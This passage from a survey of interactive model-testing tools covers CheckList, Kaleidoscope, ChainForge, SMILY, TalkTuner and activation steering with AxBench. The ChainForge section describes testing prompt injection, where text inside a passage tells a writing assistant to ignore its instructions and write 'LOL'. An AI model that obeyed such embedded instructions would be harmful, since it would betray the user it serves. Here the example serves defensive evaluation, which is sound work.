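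By the usual formula, the margin of error is about a tenth of a percentage point for the first CheckList figure and nearly six points for Kaleidoscope's. Chance can't explain a gap of 33 points, so the difference must come from which comments each test contained. The templates produced uniform sentences that nobody had posted. Errudite's search for politicians' names also returned harmless comments, such as one about Donald Trump's cameo in a film, which the model correctly didn't flag. Kaleidoscope's comments were real, and Suresh suggests that the model flagged more of them because political comments on that forum are often aggressive. But a person had chosen them, starting from examples she had in mind, so 66% isn't necessarily the rate for the whole forum.

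Kaleidoscope can also compare how a model treats two groups of comments, either by changing words in one group to create the other or by collecting real comments for both. One participant in Suresh's user study did both. When she replaced "gay" with "trans" in a set of homophobic attacks, the model's predictions didn't change significantly. When she compared real homophobic attacks with real transphobic ones, the model was 25.3% less likely to flag the transphobic ones.

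Swapping a word keeps the rest of the comment fixed, so any difference in the model's output must come from the swap, but the new comment may not resemble anything people write. Comparing real comments shows how the model would treat each group in use, but the comments may differ in length, tone or vocabulary as well as target. Together, the two results suggest that the model didn't react to the word "trans" itself and was missing something else about how people write transphobic attacks.

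In the study, ten Reddit users and three moderators each spent about an hour testing a model for a forum they knew. They took 3 to 12 minutes to build each set of comments, and the sets contained 122 comments on average. Most participants tested only whether the model flagged a set correctly, and four also tested whether its predictions changed. One moderator found that the model caught 98% of personal attacks but only 8% of comments about piracy, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would not show. He decided that the model would not suit r/movies but might suit another forum he moderated, where most removed comments were insults.

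The tool depends on the comments available. A participant who wanted positive discussions of LGBT topics from r/funny kept getting hostile ones because the forum contained few that were positive. The study had no comparison group, and Suresh did not try to measure whether participants' conclusions about the models were correct.

### Comparing prompts and models

Users of language models often want to choose among several prompts or models, and they need to compare many answers to do so. *ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023) describes a visual tool that lets users run every combination of prompt, input and model and plot the results with little or no programming.

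In one example, a developer is building a writing assistant that can expand, shorten or rewrite a passage. She wants to know whether text inside the passage can hijack it, for instance by telling the model to ignore its instructions and write "LOL". She tests three commands on four models and collects three answers to each prompt. With five such attacks, ChainForge would collect 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 180 answers, or 45 per model. A short piece of code counts an attack as successful if the answer starts with "LOL".

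Forty-five answers are enough to notice a large difference between models but not a small one. If no attack succeeds in 45 answers, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%, and if two succeed, it could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the answers come from only five attacks and a sixth might succeed every time. The count also depends on the scoring rule, under which an answer that began "Sure! LOL" would count as safe.

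Arawjo and colleagues ran a laboratory study of ChainForge, whose participants included people from outside computing, and interviewed people already using it for their own work. They describe three ways of working: exploring opportunistically, running a limited evaluation, and repeatedly refining a prompt or test. Participants used it for questions they cared about, and some uncovered subtle biases in a model's answers across languages. In a structured task, participants given the same scenario and criteria still interpreted and ranked the criteria very differently. Collecting more answers from the models would not resolve such a disagreement, because it is about what the prompt is for.

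### When software also marks the answers

A program can check whether a sentiment classifier's label is right, but a language model's answer may run to several paragraphs. Reading hundreds of these answers takes too long, so newer systems use another language model as a judge. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), which is unrelated to Suresh's tool, generates test inputs from personas (descriptions of imagined users) and uses an automated judge to score the application's answers. People define the task and the criteria, review answers one claim at a time, use their reviews to calibrate the judge, and remain accountable for its scores.

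Calibration matters because even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low failure rate. Suppose an application fails on 5% of inputs, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also marks 10% of good answers as failures. The reported rate is then

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14

This is nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the reported failures are good answers. If people mark a random sample of the same answers, they can estimate the judge's two error rates and work backwards:

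(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

The correction can be no more accurate than the human marks it is based on. It also has to be repeated for each kind of question, because a judge that is reliable on refund policies may be poor at spotting bad medical advice.

*Project Kaleidoscope* reports that its pilot and experiments suggest the workflow makes this kind of evaluation more practical. This claim is about effort and doesn't establish whether the personas produce the questions real users would ask. A team could check this by comparing the generated questions with a sample of real ones and counting how often each set leads to a failure that people confirm. So far the system tests only inputs and outputs, and its developers leave multi-step applications for future work.

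Automation also makes it easy to test hypotheses that nobody had a reason to hold. If a system tries 100 changes that make no difference, and reports every result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, it will report about five effects that don't exist. A person who reads only those five reports may find each one convincing, especially if it confirms what she already suspected. Repeating the five tests on fresh inputs would eliminate most of these false results. A person still has to decide whether the inputs resemble the ones the model will receive, whether the expected answer is right, and how many failures are too many. A failure rate that is tolerable in a filter for film discussions may be unacceptable in a clinic.

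## When one control both corrects and tests

Cai and colleagues designed SMILY's crop, example and slider tools to help pathologists get better search results, but pathologists in the user study also used them to investigate the search algorithm. When SMILY returned images that looked wrong, they searched the patient's tissue for a possible cause, such as a large benign gland taking up a quarter of the picture. One participant said, "To test my hypothesis, I [want to] cut out that second gland." If cutting out the gland also removes the odd results, the gland probably contributed to them.

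Cai and colleagues found that pathologists also used the tools to tell the algorithm's errors from their own. One kept getting images of a precancerous condition and began to wonder whether the patient had it. In such cases, pathologists removed whatever they thought was misleading the algorithm and searched again. Over time, some started cropping out troublesome areas before seeing any bad results, so they were now correcting the search with an action they had first used as a test.

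An odd result can also come from the stored data. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* describes heartbeats that look almost identical but have different labels. The annotators had seen the beats before and after each one, which neither the model nor the physician using the interface could see. A neighbour's puzzling label may therefore involve no mistake by the annotators or the model, and editing the input would not reveal the reason.

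SMILY's users also tested diagnoses. How far glands have fused helps distinguish grade 3 prostate cancer from grade 4. Some pathologists therefore moved the fused-glands slider through its range, looked at earlier patients' diagnoses, and judged where the new case belonged. Others refined a search several times and grew more confident as more images came from the grade they suspected.

### What could separate the two uses

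Cropping out a gland in SMILY and stretching a heartbeat in the 2022 paper's editor both change the input x and leave the model's parameters θ alone. Yet the 2022 paper cites SMILY as an example of feedback and presents its own editor as a tool for testing, so the difference between the two can't be the mechanism.

The user's purpose distinguishes correcting from testing, but designers can't observe it directly. *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes* (Crisan, Shang and Brochu, 2023) examines the gap between a gesture and the intention behind it. "Steering" here means guiding how a model learns. Twenty data analysts saw charts of 50 films, each with one predicted genre, and could move, recolour or resize the marks to indicate how the model should change. A researcher acted out the model's response.

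The charts contained deliberate errors and ambiguities. For instance, *Die Hard* had the label "holiday" but the prediction "action". An analyst may use the same gesture, dragging the film to the holiday group, to correct a mistake, to see which other films would move with it, or to make it count as both action and holiday, which is how 35% of the participants saw it.

A prediction made beforehand is easier to observe, because an interface can require one. CheckList and Suresh's Kaleidoscope have users specify how the model should respond. With SMILY and the heartbeat editor, users keep the prediction in their heads and can change it once they see the result. But useful testing can also start without a prediction. The MIT students who studied police stops noticed the importance of the officer while browsing similar records. People making corrections also expect something specific, which is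 that the results will improve.

Designers can also control whether an interface keeps a baseline. The heartbeat editor keeps the original row on the screen after each edit. SMILY updates its results in place, along with a scatterplot of each result's distance from the query, so a pathologist has to remember the earlier page or undo the change to restore it, as one did after a slider "went a little too far".

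A person's purpose determines whether they are correcting or testing. How much they can learn from the result depends on the prediction and baseline they compare it with, whatever the designers built the control for.

### When feedback gives poor evidence

As the mail program showed, a test is hard to interpret if the model retrains between the two runs. To test a word's effect in EluciDebug, the mail sorter with editable word weights, a user therefore needs a frozen copy of the sorter.

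Retraining is less of a problem if she wants to test the correction itself. She can compare how the sorter files the same set of messages before and after the correction. In the earlier example, raising the weight of "hockey" also affected a message reading "trade deadline". A user who had predicted that the edit would affect only messages about hockey would have learned that she was wrong.

Even when θ stays fixed, a control may change several things at once. When a pathologist crops out the second gland, SMILY also switches to searching stored patches of about the same size as the crop. The results could change because the gland is missing or because SMILY is searching a different set of patches. To find out which, she could make another crop of the same size that includes the gland. A slider has a similar problem if its direction combines two concepts, as the fused-glands slider did when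 it brought up harmless stroma.

On a recommendation feed, the earlier result disappears as well, and undoing the user's last action doesn't bring it back. The cloned TikTok accounts substituted for the missing baseline, but ordinary users have nothing like them.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to give it too much weight. Cai and colleagues warn that refining a search could encourage it, because a pathologist can keep making adjustments until the results support her first impression. She might also think the results are improving when they aren't, like the people who used placebo sliders on a feed. The pathology study found no sign of worse decisions, but it was small.

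A result supports a diagnosis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the diagnosis were wrong. Suppose a pathologist considers grades 3 and 4 equally likely. She turns up the fused-glands slider, and images of grade 4 cancer fill the page. The slider pulls every search towards fused glands, so this might happen for 95% of patients with grade 4 and 90% of those with grade 3. The probability of grade 4 is now

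0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

She has learned almost nothing, however convincing the page looks. Cropping the image to one doubtful gland could be more informative, because the search then depends on the patient's own tissue. If the search returned mostly grade 4 images for 80% of patients with grade 4 and 30% of those with grade 3, that result would raise the probability of grade 4 to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30), or 73%.

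Refining by example is particularly risky as a way to track a diagnosis, because this tool searches from the chosen examples and ignores the patient's image. A pathologist who keeps choosing grade 4 images will keep getting them. One pathologist found it reassuring to see "more of the same" after each round, but the agreement between rounds comes largely from the user's own choices.

Cai and colleagues suggest two remedies for future systems. One is to highlight refinements that the user hasn't tried, such as moving the slider towards separate glands. SMILY's list of sliders already did some of this. One participant said that glancing at the list could bring to mind a feature they wouldn't otherwise have considered, although another said the tools made them think "maybe too much".

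The other remedy is to alert the user when a refinement increases the evidence for a diagnosis she isn't focusing on. Suppose a refinement raises the number of grade 4 images on a page of 15 from six to eight, and the number of grade 5 images from one to four. A pathologist looking for grade 4 would notice the increase she expected, and the alert would draw her attention to grade 5. SMILY lets users filter the results to the diagnoses they want to compare, so the alert would also have to count the images that the filter hides.

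### Observation and collaboration

Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, classify interfaces by how closely they connect to the model:

| Level | What the user can do | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | Look at a fixed display | LIME's highlighting |
| Interactive observation | Change inputs or examine internal values | Prospector |
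| Interactive collaboration | Give feedback that changes the model or its decisions | Explanatory debugging |

Interactive observation uses "forward" interactions, in which a user changes the model's input and sees the output. Collaboration adds "backward" interactions, in which the user's feedback affects the model's reasoning. A collaborative interface keeps the forward interactions, so people can also use it to test the model. This account describes EluciDebug better than the 2022 contrast does.

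To show how collaboration can work, Gehrmann and colleagues built a summariser with a "hook", an internal choice that users can see and change. For each word in an article, the hook determines whether the summariser may copy it. If z stands for the setting of the hook, the probability of the next word y is

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) · p(z | x)

where the sum runs over all the possible settings.

In a simplified case, the summariser draws on sentence A with probability 0.7 or sentence B with probability 0.3. It writes "ocean" with probability 0.1 if it uses A and 0.8 if it uses B, so the overall probability of "ocean" is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. If the user deselects A, only B is left and the probability rises to 0.8. If she types "ocean" herself, the system can estimate that the word came from B with probability (0.3 × 0.8) / 0.31, or about 0.77.

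In their demonstration, an invented user dislikes a sentence in the summary. She deletes it, looks up which part of the article influenced it most, deselects that part and requests another sentence. This corrects the summary, but to test whether that part of the article led to the sentence she disliked, she would also need to request a sentence without deselecting anything, because the summariser might have written something different anyway.

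Placing a tool in one of the three levels still requires considering the user's purpose. Users of Seq2seq-Vis can constrain what a translation model writes, but Gehrmann and colleagues count this earlier tool of theirs as interactive observation because the aim is to understand the model's errors. SMILY is also hard to place because its users crop the input, a forward interaction, to get different results.

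### Steering a language model

Language models offer a recent example of controls with both uses. A language model writes one token at a time, which is a word or part of one. Activations are the lists of numbers that its layers produce on the way to each token. Steering changes these numbers while the model runs:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the original list, w is a direction associated with a concept, and α is the strength of the change. The remaining layers then use h′ instead of h. A simple way to find w is to average the activations for texts that contain the concept and subtract the average for texts that don't, much as Rocchio's formula does with relevant and irrelevant documents.

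SMILY's sliders use the same addition, q + tV, but the shifted query only determines which stored images to retrieve. In a language model, the shift affects the text the model writes, so too strong a shift can make the writing worse. In the notation R(x, θ, s), the strength is a setting s, while the prompt x and the parameters θ stay fixed.

### A dashboard for a chatbot's assumptions

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses steering to let people see and change what a chatbot infers about them. The chatbot runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model whose activations the researchers could access. Their interface, TalkTuner, displays the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the conversation. The user can "pin" an estimate, for example by setting "male" to 100%, and the chatbot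 rewrites its answer.

To find the directions for each attribute, the researchers had language models role-play 13,900 conversations with different kinds of user. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations from these conversations. For the "reading" probes, they followed the user's last message with a sentence from the chatbot that stopped just before naming the attribute. The "control" probes used the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot would normally reply.

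For each attribute, the steering test used 30 questions whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 compared two answers to each question, generated with the attribute pushed in opposite directions, and had to identify which was which.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute recognised, reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
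| Attribute recognised, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Answers matched, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Answers matched, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly better at recognising each attribute, while the control probes were better at changing the answers. With 30 questions, the gap was four answers for gender and one for socioeconomic status, so the consistent pattern is stronger evidence than any single difference. Some effects were hard to anticipate. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

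### Nineteen people and their dashboards

Chen and colleagues then asked 19 people to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. Participants used an ordinary chatbot, one with the dashboard for viewing only, and one with the controls. After six turns, the estimates of participants' age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

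An estimate can be wrong about the user and still explain the chatbot's behavior. One man saw that the dashboard had estimated that he was female, which explained why the chatbot kept recommending dresses. For him, pinning "male" was a way to correct the estimate.

Many participants used the same pins to see how the model would answer other people. Nearly half found biased answers. One who had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got an eight-day one after setting socioeconomic status to low. Three noticed that answers became more detailed when they pinned "male".

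These are useful discoveries, but one rewritten answer is limited evidence of bias. Some other change to the model's internal state might also have altered the length of the trip, which a participant could check by pinning an unrelated attribute. The researchers also assumed that the model represents the four attributes independently. If it doesn't, lowering socioeconomic status may lower education as well. A pin also sets an attribute to an extreme, so the answer may differ from what a person on a low income would get in an ordinary conversation. Comparing steered answers with conversations in which users mention their circumstances would help settle this.

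Participants liked the dashboard, rating their wish to see the estimates at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its estimates were accurate, and finding stereotyped answers often reduced trust. One woman got better answers after pinning "male" and was sad that the better settings didn't match her own profile. Losing some trust seems reasonable here. Nearly all the participants were students or researchers, and other people might explore less or be more uncomfortable with what they saw.

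### Detecting a concept and producing it

The difference between the two kinds of probe is much larger in a bigger comparison. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each concept, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions and tried 14 steering strengths, choosing the best strength on half of the instructions and measuring the results on the other half.

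Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0.

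*AxBench* also tests whether each method can detect a concept in existing text. The detection score below is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
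| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detects concepts almost as well as any method but is nearly useless for steering. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. Likewise, choosing these features for better detection greatly improved detection but had no effect on steering. A direction that tracks a concept evidently does not always make the model write about it.

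Prompting changes x, fine-tuning changes θ and steering changes s. Of the three, prompting is best for a user who only wants an answer about baseball. Wu and colleagues also found that, with every steering method, models followed instructions less well as the steering strength increased. A stronger reason to steer is to study what happens inside the model, which a prompt can't show.

Better tools have improved the results. Along with the benchmark, Wu and colleagues released directions for 16,000 concepts, which they found with the methods in the third and fourth rows of the table. People need access to the model's activations to apply these directions, so those who use a chatbot through a company's website depend on the company to provide such controls.

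### Finding features that steer

The poor scores for sparse autoencoders may be partly due to bad labels, because *AxBench* relied on feature labels that another language model had generated. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) named the features with the topic tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that is often active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others gets the label "baseball". They excluded rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches from each of 11 forums.

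Jørgensen and Hansen then replaced the chosen feature's value with a fixed number while the model generated text. Features from several forums steered about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in *AxBench*, though less well than prompting. When they removed the check on whether a feature seemed likely to affect the output, the scores fell only slightly. They were surprised that features they had matched to tags by correlation alone often changed the text in the expected way.

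The comparison with *AxBench* isn't entirely even. Common tags such as "baseball" are easier to work into an answer than many of the original labels, and prompting improved with them too. But steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, so easier labels probably don't explain the whole gain. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each feature and write that *AxBench* used one strength throughout. *AxBench* describes choosing a strength for each concept, so this is unlikely to account for the difference. The results apply to the best-matched features and don't show how well a typical one would steer.

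### What a changed answer proves

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering confirms a feature's label. They reason that a feature can appear to mean different things in different collections of text, whereas steering is an experiment. If turning up a feature labeled "baseball" produces output about baseball, the label is not just an accident of the posts they used.

This is good evidence that the feature can cause the model to write about baseball, but it doesn't show that the label is right. The feature might stand for sport in general, and baseball might be the sport that Gemma mentions most readily. Checking which posts activate the feature can help. Suppose it is active in 100 posts, including all 40 posts about baseball. Only 40% of the posts it picks out are then about baseball, even though it misses none of the baseball posts. Jørgensen and Hansen note that such a lopsided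 result probably indicates a broader or related category. This check is imperfect, because people often leave out tags for topics they mention only briefly.

The benchmark's scoring doesn't resolve the question either. The judge sees the proposed label and rates whether the concept is present, so an answer about baseball would score well even if "sport" were the better name. A stricter test would have the judge name the concept without seeing the label, as a pathologist did for SMILY's sliders.

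A changed output is also weaker evidence if the same change was likely to happen for other reasons. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would seldom make a model discuss baseball, but it might well make an answer shorter or less detailed. The Maldives itinerary is therefore weaker evidence than an answer that turns to baseball unprompted. Trying several random directions would show which changes are common side effects. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

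A feature that makes the model write about baseball may also not be what the model relies on when it reads about baseball. To test this, a researcher could switch the feature off, see whether the model's answers to questions about a baseball game change, and check that its answers about other subjects stay the same.

### The systems compared

The table applies the three questions from the mail program to the main systems. The comparison has two columns because the answers depend on whether the user is correcting or testing.

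| System and action | What changes | What stays fixed | Comparison when correcting | Comparison when testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILY: crop out a gland | x, and the set of patches searched | θ | The images the pathologist wanted | Her prediction and the earlier results |
| SMILY: move a slider | s | x and θ | The images the pathologist wanted | Her prediction and the results at other settings |
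| EluciDebug: raise a word's weight | θ | x and s | The folder the user wanted | The predicted effect on other messages |
| Interactive case model: mark a feature as important | θ, including the groups | The items | The grouping the user wanted | The predicted grouping and the earlier one |
| YouTube: press "Not interested" | The user's history in x, and possibly θ | Nothing for certain | The feed the user wanted | A similar account that didn't press it |
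| Glass-Box: ask "Why despite my age?" | s | x and θ | A more relevant reason | The user's guess about which facts mattered |
| Glass-Box: change a personal detail | x | θ and s | The applicant's true details | The prediction and the original decision |
| Heartbeat editor: stretch a beat | x | θ and s | No such use reported | The prediction and the original row |
| What-If Tool: change a value | x | θ and s | No such use reported | The prediction and the original score |
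| CheckList: run a template | x, many times | θ and s | No such use reported | The expected answers |
| Collaborative summariser: deselect a sentence | s | x and θ | The summary the user wanted | A summary made without deselecting it |
| TalkTuner: pin an attribute | s | x and θ | An answer that suits the user | Answers with other pins or none |
| Sparse autoencoder: turn up a feature | s | x and θ | The topic the user wanted | The feature's label and the unsteered answer |
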